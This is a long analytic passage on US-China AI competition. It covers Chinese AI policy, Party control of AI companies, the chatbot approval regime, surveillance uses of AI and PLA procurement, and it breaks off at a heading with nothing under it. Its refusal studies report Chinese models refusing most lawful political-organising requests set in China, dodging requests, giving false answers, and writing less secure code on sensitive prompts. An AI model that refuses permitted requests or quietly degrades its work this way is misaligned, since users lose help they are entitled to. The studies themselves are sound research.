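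American talk of an AI race may also weaken the position of people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the US released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

The Commission called for an American AGI project in November 2024, and the White House published its plan in July 2025. Yet when the State Council published AI Plus a month later, it still left out AGI. Chip controls changed Chinese policy more than talk of a race did, perhaps because they did immediate damage to Chinese companies.

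American success in AI might do more than American rhetoric to make China race. If US models were clearly speeding up their own development, China's leaders would have a reason to race even if nobody in Washington called it a race. Changing the rhetoric would then do little to reassure them. They would want evidence that the United States was limiting the most dangerous work or would not use AI to threaten China's nuclear deterrent.

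China's present restraint could end quickly, and the United States might regret having assumed it was permanent. This possibility also weakens the critics' case against maintaining a lead, but it doesn't justify racing now, because a visible American sprint could itself end that restraint.

### Whether wide use is still a threat

China could endanger other countries without building AGI. AI Plus includes using AI for "public security early warning", managing public security and controlling online information. The State Council also wants officials to get better at using AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". The new Five-Year Plan prioritises the PLA's shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, which relies heavily on AI and autonomous systems, according to Janes, a defence publisher.

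Wide use could also give China power abroad. Chinese cloud companies are expanding in developing countries, where governments and businesses may come to depend on their services. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke acknowledge that Chinese open models often censor politically sensitive subjects. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain most from a technology by spreading it throughout their economies. If he is right, a race for adoption may matter more than a race to invent AGI.

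The different-race view is therefore compatible with much of the threat claim. But it undermines Aschenbrenner's and the Commission's case for racing to superintelligence, which depends on China trying to get there first or being likely to start trying soon.

Some Trump administration officials seemed to agree with the critics about AGI but to draw a different conclusion. Transformer reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks said that winning meant a world that runs on American technology. Both positions fit Chan's account of China, but Sacks's still leads to a policy of seeking dominance.

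Chan wants most of the US effort to go into improving American AI and making it benefit Americans. If China is competing through adoption, that means getting useful AI into American companies and offering other countries products they can afford. The US would still need defences against surveillance exports and military AI.

### Signs of a change of course

Outsiders can't read Xi's mind, but a serious attempt to reach AGI first would probably require changes that they could see.

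| Area | Evidence so far | What would suggest a race to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Official goals | Numerical targets for adoption, with one clause on exploring general AI | A deadline for AGI, or orders that put it ahead of wide use |
| Computing power | A planned national network to make better use of scattered data centres | The government reserves most advanced chips for one project or a few laboratories |
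| Spending | Much smaller AI budgets than those of American companies | As chips become available, they go mainly to training ever larger models |
| Openness | Leading laboratories publish research and release open-weight models | Several laboratories stop publishing at once, on government orders |
| Safety rules | Official calls for monitoring and human control | Exemptions that let frontier developers skip security reviews to save time |

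Each of these signs could have another explanation. The Five-Year Plan already proposes exploring very large computing clusters, which could serve millions of ordinary users as well as train a frontier model. Alibaba might close its models to earn more from them. Central control of chips together with sudden secrecy would be much harder to explain commercially. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country yet has the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race.

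Some developments would strengthen the critics' case instead. If Chinese companies obtained many more advanced chips and used most of them to run cheap services, that would suggest that wide use is a preference and not just a response to a shortage of chips. If the Chinese government offered to let foreign inspectors check the country's largest training runs, that would be stronger evidence, because a government planning a secret sprint would have the most to lose from inspections.

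## How the Party controls AI companies and their models

Whether China could switch from spreading AI to racing for AGI depends partly on how much power the Chinese Communist Party has over the companies that would build it. People who want the US to stay ahead of China in AI tend to assume the Party has a lot. For example, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) told the US Commerce Department that the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges private Chinese companies to cooperate with the authorities.

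The Party could control AI in three ways. It could censor what chatbots tell the public. It could demand access to a company's data, models or engineers whenever it needed them. Or it could decide what laboratories build. Each kind of control needs its own evidence, because a government that censors films doesn't necessarily tell studios which films to make.

### How a chatbot gets approved

The veto over content is the easiest control to document because the rules are public. China issued its Interim Measures for generative AI in summer 2023. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment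 and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before it opens to the public. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had done so, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

Most of the detail is in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect that November. It lists 31 risks. Some are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, while others are common concerns in other countries too, such as pornography, gender discrimination and leaking trade secrets. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, describes the standard's 2024 draft as recommended but potentially binding in practice.

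Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has built a chatbot called Lantern. To open it to the public, the company would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Clean the training data.** Staff sample every source and reject any in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, they check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and 96 percent must pass.
2. **Write the tests.** The company needs at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with new ones every month. At least 850 must cover the 17 risks in the standard's first two groups, which deal with "socialist core values" and discrimination. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates it weekly.
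3. **Test Lantern's answers.** At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks.
4. **Test its refusals.** Lantern faces at least 500 questions that it should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. In the 2024 draft, a model had to refuse more than 95 percent of the questions in the first set.
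5. **Apply to the regulator.** The company submits its keyword list, its test questions and its rules for the workers who label training data. Officials then get access to Lantern and run tests of their own.
6. **Keep watch.** After the launch, staff monitor what Lantern produces, and the company suspends users who repeatedly enter forbidden content. A major update means another round of tests.

The questions Lantern has to answer prevent it from passing by refusing to discuss China at all, so its developers must teach it acceptable answers. Chinese developers also advertise their scores on C-Eval and CMMLU, two benchmarks that partly test whether a model can discuss the political system correctly, according to China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025).

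Companies have some latitude under this system. They run most of the tests themselves, and Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who thinks companies could hide forbidden training data from regulators. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. But provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000. During a campaign in 2025, the CAC reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of political and pornographic content.

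This is a strong veto, but it applies only to services for the public. Lantern's developers could train a far more powerful model for their own use without putting it through these tests.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, usually 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 3 percent of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the late Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

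The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't explain most of it. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. That fits the theory that the rules caused the refusals, although Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a better-controlled experiment on newer models. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, each in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. They gave the resulting 216 prompts, in English, to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

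| Share of requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed a user in China to official channels. The Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests for help organising people, compared with 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They often refused even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research found the same pattern in Chinese social media censorship, which tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might lead to collective action.

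The models were less likely to treat China differently from other countries when asked in Chinese than in English. But they dodged 23 percent of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting only open refusals would therefore understate how often the models avoid political requests in Chinese.

US government tests found a similar pattern. In September 2025 CAISI reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as four American models did. Even so, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in only 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic. Using a larger set of questions, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with 7 percent of Party talking points in English and about 26 percent in Chinese.

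CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and the commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The academic studies are therefore a useful check on CAISI's findings. CAISI may also publish fewer results to check in future. Its May 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave figures on capability and cost but none on political content. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that the agency had reportedly stopped publishing results on political content, even though the AI Action Plan directed it to study the subject.

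A model can favour Beijing without Beijing controlling its developer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight et al. (2026) report that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. They trace this partly to state media in the training data, which can affect models from companies that China doesn't regulate. Researchers found the pattern in GPT-4o and Claude Opus, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied et al. (2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages and found some censorship in all three groups, mostly suited to each developer's home audience.

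The Chinese models refused far more requests about China than the American ones did. The approval tests, which reward refusals on political subjects, are a more likely cause than state media in the training data, which can't easily explain the difference. None of these studies can prove that the tests are the cause, because researchers can't see the companies' training decisions.

### Whether downloaded models keep the slant

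Many people run Chinese open-weight models outside the CAC's control. If the censorship were only a filter on the company's website, they could avoid it by downloading the model.

Some of the censorship comes from filters. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's online service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts and found almost identical censorship in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin, while CAISI found much less in English. Such filters may explain the difference between the two findings.

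Party control also extends to the models themselves. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature, or internal pattern of activity, linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers measured how the feature affected answers to 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. Earlier research described in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's censorship persists across languages and carries over to models distilled from it.

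Censorship in a Chinese model doesn't always carry over to models built from it. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it answered that the evidence shows China held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". However, *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official slant.

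These findings are compatible if removing the slant takes deliberate work that many developers won't do. A company that uses a Chinese model to sort invoices has little reason to check the model's answers about Taiwan. But it might have other reasons to test the model. Just Security reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive subjects in a prompt made R1 up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws.

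Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them. That frustrates Americans who want to ban Chinese models, but it also limits the Party, which can't stop a foreign developer from retraining a Chinese model to discuss Tiananmen Square.

### Access on demand

The case for a stronger kind of control usually rests on Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law* (2017), which requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep that work secret. China's earlier Counterespionage Law mostly required people to help prevent spying, while the 2017 law obliges them to assist with many kinds of intelligence work, as WITA's *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* explains. The agencies they must help include military intelligence and may operate abroad, according to a summary by China Justice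 Observer.

Article 7 doesn't specify any limits on what an agency can demand, though the phrase "in accordance with the law" might imply some. Premier Li Keqiang said in 2019 that China would never ask its companies to spy on other countries, but a company that objected to a demand would depend on courts that answer to the Party. Article 7 doesn't transfer ownership, so it doesn't support Herman's claim that private AI work automatically belongs to the PLA.

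Two other laws deal with data more directly. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to give technical help to the police and state security agencies. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when those agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations, and to get official permission before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force. DeepSeek keeps its users' data in China, so these laws cover what an American types into its app. They have much less reach over someone who runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on a computer in the United States.

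Little public evidence shows how often Chinese agencies use these powers on AI companies. Because the law also requires secrecy, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that they rarely do. It is prudent to assume that a Chinese laboratory would hand over a model or its data if the security services insisted.

For people who fear that China will reach superintelligence first, the Party's power to access models may matter most, because a government that can take over a finished model doesn't need to have planned its development.

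### Who decides what laboratories build

The Party has several ways to influence research, but the evidence that it chooses what AI laboratories work on is much thinner.

The Party's charter requires a Party branch in any workplace with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for the branch's activities. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before managers make them. In a private company, the branch has a narrower formal role, mainly to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law. Outsiders know very little about what these branches do inside AI laboratories.

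A small state shareholding can give officials a more definite role in a company. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes Doubao, and gained one of the three seats on its board. Such stakes can come with special rights over content. One director can watch management closely, but has far less control than someone running a research programme.

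Public money gives officials influence over AI companies without formal orders. In 2025, Beijing-based Z.ai took investments from companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Local governments compete to attract promising AI companies, and a mayor who wants jobs may have different priorities from a planner in Beijing. The central government also has not pooled computing power to decide who can train a frontier model.

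Officials have sometimes tried to influence AI companies' technical choices, but the companies can't always comply. According to press reports in 2025, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but the company went back to training on Nvidia's after persistent technical problems.

The firmest known interventions have been attempts to restrict activity. In 2025 the press reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had to surrender their passports. China's revised Counterespionage Law allows restrictions on entering and leaving the country, according to Mondaq, but it isn't clear that officials relied on it here.

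The Party's control can extend to AI companies that have moved abroad. Manus's Chinese founders had moved the company, which makes AI agents, to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. China's commerce ministry announced a review the next month, and in April 2026 the state planning agency prohibited the takeover and told the companies to undo it. In this way, the Party can keep a company's technology and staff from American buyers, though this is easier than getting a laboratory to make a breakthrough.

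Chinese laboratories also behave like rivals. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai compete for the same engineers and customers, and several of their heads talk about AGI while official plans concentrate on adoption. The open release of their best models gives away technology that a controlling state might prefer to keep, but it is weak evidence of independence because Xi has called for open-source AI. A company that kept releasing its weights after officials told it to stop would be better evidence.

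The evidence only partly supports the premise that the Party can direct Chinese AI. The Party can almost certainly block a product or a sale, and it can probably get access to what a company has already made. There is no good public evidence that it manages frontier research from day to day. But the Manus case suggests that it could intervene quickly if it decided that AGI was urgent, and Chinese laboratories' current freedom wouldn't protect them.

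### What Washington can demand of American companies

The US government also has considerable power over its AI companies. The main difference is what the companies can do about it.

| Kind of control | US government powers | What courts can review |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over content | No general licence for chatbots, but agencies can set terms for the models they buy | Whether a restriction violates the constitutional right to free speech |
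| Access on demand | Search warrants, foreign intelligence orders, and FBI letters demanding certain records | Judges approve warrants and intelligence orders in advance; companies can challenge the FBI's letters |
| Direction of research | Research funding, priority for defence orders, export controls and bans on foreign takeovers | Whether officials stayed within the law; a president's decision to block a takeover is largely exempt, but the process is not |

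An American court would almost certainly strike down an approval test like Lantern's. The federal government can still use its purchasing to pressure companies over their models' output. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

The US government's powers to access company data are closer to China's than many people assume. The court that approves foreign intelligence orders meets in secret and usually hears only from the government, and companies often can't tell customers about a demand. But a judge outside the executive branch must approve many of these demands, and Congress wrote limits into the laws that authorize them.

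American companies have also refused demands in public. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone.

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. An appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. The government could punish Anthropic for refusing, but it had to defend the punishment before judges it did not control. Chinese companies can also sue government agencies, but the law bars suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs,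 and the Party oversees the judges.

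## AI in surveillance and repression

Many Chinese AI companies sell to the police. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao et al., 2023) counted about 28,000 contracts between 2013 and 2019 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. Anthropic and others argue that such tools let the Party repress more people with fewer enforcers, and that China is spreading this power to autocrats abroad.

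### How AI could replace enforcers

Repression takes a lot of labour because someone has to watch people, decide which of them are dangerous and punish them. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of roughly 16 million, besides its many informers. At that ratio, China would need nearly 8 million staff. The state has to pay these people and trust them not to take bribes, warn their friends or refuse orders.

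Cameras and software already do much of the surveillance, and software can search what they collect for a face or a pattern. Punishment still mostly requires people, because officers have to make arrests, although a program can delete a post or close an account on its own. Realistically, today's technology can let fewer people monitor a population and direct police to the people the state is looking for. Replacing the officers too would require the obedient robots that Aschenbrenner imagines.

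### Xinjiang

The best-documented case is Xinjiang, where the Party has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officers' own reports. In 2019 Human Rights Watch analysed the code of an app that officers used with the platform and found that it prompted them to investigate people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours.

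Later that year, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked bulletin with the platform's results for one week in June 2017. The platform had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant the camps, and detained another 706 as criminal suspects.

Human investigators would have needed far longer to pick out so many people. But a rule about electricity use needs only a database, so the bulletin is poor evidence that the Party needed advanced AI. Xinjiang was also expanding its police force. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 security jobs that the region advertised in the year from August 2016. The software let this growing force repress many more people. Most of the leaked files date from before 2020, and outsiders know much less about how the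 platform works now.

### Ordinary policing

Methods that police developed in Xinjiang have spread to the rest of China, as Ryan, Allen and colleagues found in *The party's AI* (2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. In 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against strict Covid-19 lockdowns. Police later went to the homes of protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, and warned them not to protest again.

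After recognising a face, police still have to combine data from many departments and act on it quickly, and officials hope AI will help with this too. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, ordered a system that would spot illegal parking and street vendors and "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms". According to the order, the system would overturn the old model of manual monitoring and street patrols.

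Chinese authorities have also brought AI into prisons and courts. A prison in Guangzhou used facial recognition at roll call to flag inmates who looked angry, so that a psychologist could intervene. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told all courts to develop an AI system by 2025, though it said AI would never make rulings. Chinese courts convict 99.7 percent of defendants, so a defendant misidentified by AI has little chance of correcting the mistake at trial.

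Ryan and colleagues rely heavily on procurement notices, police posts and state media. These sources are good evidence of what officials want but weaker evidence that the systems work, because police forces and their suppliers both have reasons to boast.

### What language models have added

Governments can use facial recognition to find people and language models to read what they write. Chinese platforms already used AI to delete banned posts within seconds, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies, making it cheaper for them to obey the rules. But after reviewing more than 100 job advertisements for censors, Ryan and colleagues concluded that the companies still need people for political and cultural judgements.

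Many local police forces announced in 2025 that they were using DeepSeek's models. Police in Weiyuan county in Gansu province said theirs could analyse suspects' movements and help decide where to send officers. Prison authorities in Fujian said they were using DeepSeek to build profiles of inmates from their communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments. But according to the study, the use of generative AI in city surveillance is still at a fairly early stage.

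Language models could change surveillance most for ethnic minorities. Commercial models, including DeepSeek's, do not handle Uyghur or Tibetan well enough for effective monitoring, and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers. The state is therefore paying for models that can monitor text, audio and video in these languages. OpenAI banned a user, probably connected to a government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model".

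The most detailed account of police use comes from another banned ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against the Party's critics. According to the reports, teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers and used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing posts.

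The same reports said that the province had 300 people working on these operations, and that other provinces had similar teams. OpenAI couldn't verify everything in the reports, but it found accounts and hashtags that matched them. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reported that Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained". If the staffing figures are right, language models have so far helped a large workforce do more, much as software did in Xinjiang.

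### Whether police AI prevents protest

*AI-tocracy*, a paper by four economists, offers the best statistical evidence on whether AI strengthens the Party's control. It combines police contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

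Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both. Beraja and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect using only the unrest they could predict from the weather, since conditions such as thunderstorms can affect whether people protest. This estimate was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38.

They then asked whether the purchases worked. Comparing places with and without AI would mislead, because police buy more where they expect trouble. The economists instead tested whether weather that usually favours protest had less effect where police already owned more facial recognition. In standard deviations, their basic result is:

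*increase in unrest from favourable weather = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI*

Where police owned an average amount of AI, favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92. Where they owned one standard deviation more, the increase was 0.69, a quarter less. Buying high-resolution cameras along with AI cut the effect of the weather by about half, but cameras alone had no effect. AI that banks, hospitals and schools bought had no clear effect either, which suggests that the police systems made the difference, rather than a more modern local government.

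The study also has the most direct evidence of how AI affects enforcers. Police departments hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs. This supports the claim that AI replaces some of the people who carry out surveillance, though the data cover hiring, not the size of the whole force.

The economists also tracked the companies that supplied the police. After a company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49 percent. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression can therefore help fund a stronger AI industry.

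These results have several limits. The estimate of how well AI prevents unrest is imprecise, and two of its four versions pass only a loose test of statistical significance. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so it is least informative about the place with the harshest repression. Most of the new products were small improvements. The economists do not believe AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end before police began using language models, and the newer evidence consists of documents and cases that don't measure effects on protest.

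### Surveillance exports

The same economists studied foreign sales in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2023). They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, mostly by searching company websites and news reports. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. China led in "smart city" systems, which often include public cameras, with 158 deals, followed by Germany with 124.

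The two largest exporters had different customers. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the world's 100 largest economies.

| Type of importing country | From China | From the US | From all exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, partly because they are richer. After allowing for wealth, distance and trade in other advanced technologies, Beraja and colleagues found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales had no such bias. Chinese aid didn't explain the pattern.

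Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a purchase that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. The economists found no similar increase in purchases from the United States.

Anthropic claims that Chinese exports have helped autocrats stifle dissent. A study by economists makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later held elections that were less free and fair. Only one of 21 heavy buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light buyers. But a ruler already tightening control might buy cameras and rig elections at the same time, and the economists say the link may not be causal.

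Elections also got worse in autocracies and weak democracies that bought American systems during unrest, although that estimate is less certain. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had publicly restricted such sales. Western companies also helped China build its own surveillance system early on, according to Ryan and colleagues.

China may now have more surveillance technology to sell. The same study found that China wants to use its minority-language monitoring in countries along the Belt and Road, its international infrastructure programme. Some Uyghurs and Tibetans live in those countries.

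### What it means for American security

Most victims of this repression are in China. Their suffering is a serious reason to oppose it, but it doesn't by itself make Americans less safe. The repression could endanger them indirectly if AI kept the Party in power longer or freed it to take more risks abroad. The protest study offers some support for the first possibility but didn't test the second.

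China's help to other autocrats is also an indirect danger to the United States. A ruler who uses Chinese equipment to survive protests may then side with Beijing or let Chinese companies run important systems. Nobody has shown how often this happens, and the export study measured elections, not foreign policy.

The direct danger to Americans is easier to document, and it falls mainly on Chinese dissidents and their families. The police-linked ChatGPT user described operatives who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. The user also described others who forged US county court documents to try to get a social media post or account removed. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese network that secretly campaigned against American data centres and targeted overseas Chinese.

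AI has not made this propaganda very persuasive. The police-linked user reported that one unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms and that fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. The harassment does more damage, because frightening one person doesn't require an audience. The user also claimed in reports that some dissidents had posted less or given up.

### Whether a US lead would help

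A US lead can't take away what Chinese police already have, including facial recognition and the language models they have downloaded.

Anthropic replies that frontier AI will make surveillance "cheaper to maintain, far more pervasive, and more sophisticated". Ryan and colleagues found weaknesses that support this: police struggle to combine their data, censorship still needs human judgement, and today's models are poor at Uyghur. A much better model could help with all three. It might let the state follow each citizen's messages, purchases and journeys as closely as the Stasi followed a few suspects.

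Reading everyone's messages may not require a frontier model. Suppose a model processed 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a day for each of a billion people. At ten cents per million tokens, roughly what developers have charged for small models, this would cost $1 million a day, which China could easily afford.

Accuracy is a better reason to worry about frontier AI. If the small model wrongly flagged one person in 100, police would have 10 million innocent people to investigate. A better model that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would reduce that to 1 million, saving a great deal of police work. But the Party may not always care about such mistakes. In Xinjiang, officials sent most of the people on the platform's list to camps.

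A US lead would therefore delay better surveillance more than prevent it. If Chinese developers matched an American model seven months later, Chinese police would get its abilities about seven months later, or sooner if the American model was open-weight. A delay could still spare many people from that surveillance, especially Uyghurs and Tibetans, whose languages current models handle badly.

Replacing Chinese suppliers with American ones would help people in other autocracies only if the American suppliers refused dangerous customers or limited what those customers could do with the technology. Beraja and colleagues suggest rules like those for goods with both civilian and military uses. Washington could impose such rules on American companies whether or not they had the best models.

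A US lead in AI might also protect dissidents in the United States by helping American companies discover operations against them. ChatGPT refused to help the police-linked user plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, but the campaign apparently went ahead anyway. OpenAI learned about the wider operations because the user came back to have ChatGPT edit the status reports. Once Chinese models can edit such reports well enough, American companies will have fewer chances to discover these operations.

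## What AI adds to China's military and cyber power

The PLA and China's state hackers could use AI directly against the United States and its allies. Public evidence shows fairly clearly what the PLA wants from AI, but much less clearly what AI capabilities it has.

### Intelligentised warfare

PLA writers describe three stages of military modernisation. Mechanisation supplied ships, tanks and aircraft, and "informatisation" connected them through data networks. In the third stage, "intelligentisation", AI sorts the information those networks collect so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely.

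*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) links this to two PLA doctrines. System destruction warfare aims to paralyse an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. Multi-domain precision warfare uses AI to help find such weak points. The three work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has produced much of the public research on the subject.

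The PLA has reason to want software that advises commanders, because it has not fought a major war since 1979 and its leaders distrust their own officers' judgement. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 articles by Chinese officers, engineers and academics from 2020 to 2022. Many of these experts saw AI as a unique chance to catch up with the United States but worried that the PLA was still behind in building and using it.

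### How civilian AI reaches the armed forces

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's military factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of his defence policy. Fusion also brings civilian companies and universities into military work. Beijing hopes to give the PLA their technology and to make the PLA's state-owned suppliers compete.

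*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. It identifies 1,560 winners and looks more closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts.

| Type of supplier | Total value, where disclosed | Average contract | Leading supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 | China Electronics Technology Group, 90 contracts |
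| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 | iFlytek Digital, 20 contracts |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 92 contracts |

Companies that reported no state ownership made up 243 of the 338 suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Some of them probably have undisclosed state ties. State-owned companies still won the largest contracts.

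The purchases varied widely. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to a speech-recognition company that helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang, won a contract for speech processing and translation. Harbin Engineering University worked on swarms of underwater drones. According to Chin's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution, signed 14 AI-related defence contracts in the two years. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects sensors to weapons. The private company Tengden has supplied a complete military drone system, which Defense One (2025) reported as one of the first known cases of its kind.

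These contracts mostly show the PLA acting as a customer. Companies compete for its business because military work can bring higher profits, subsidies and further, unadvertised contracts. The Party therefore doesn't have to force civilian companies to help the armed forces, although it probably could. So many suppliers are also harder to sanction, and the United States had not sanctioned most of the private companies and research institutions in the data.

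The 2,090 notices that included a price totaled $535.5 million, well under 1 percent of China's military spending over the two years. The true total is higher because the data leave out classified contracts. But the "AI-related" label also covers virtual reality equipment and data collection, so some of the money went to things most people would not call AI.

### What the PLA has asked for

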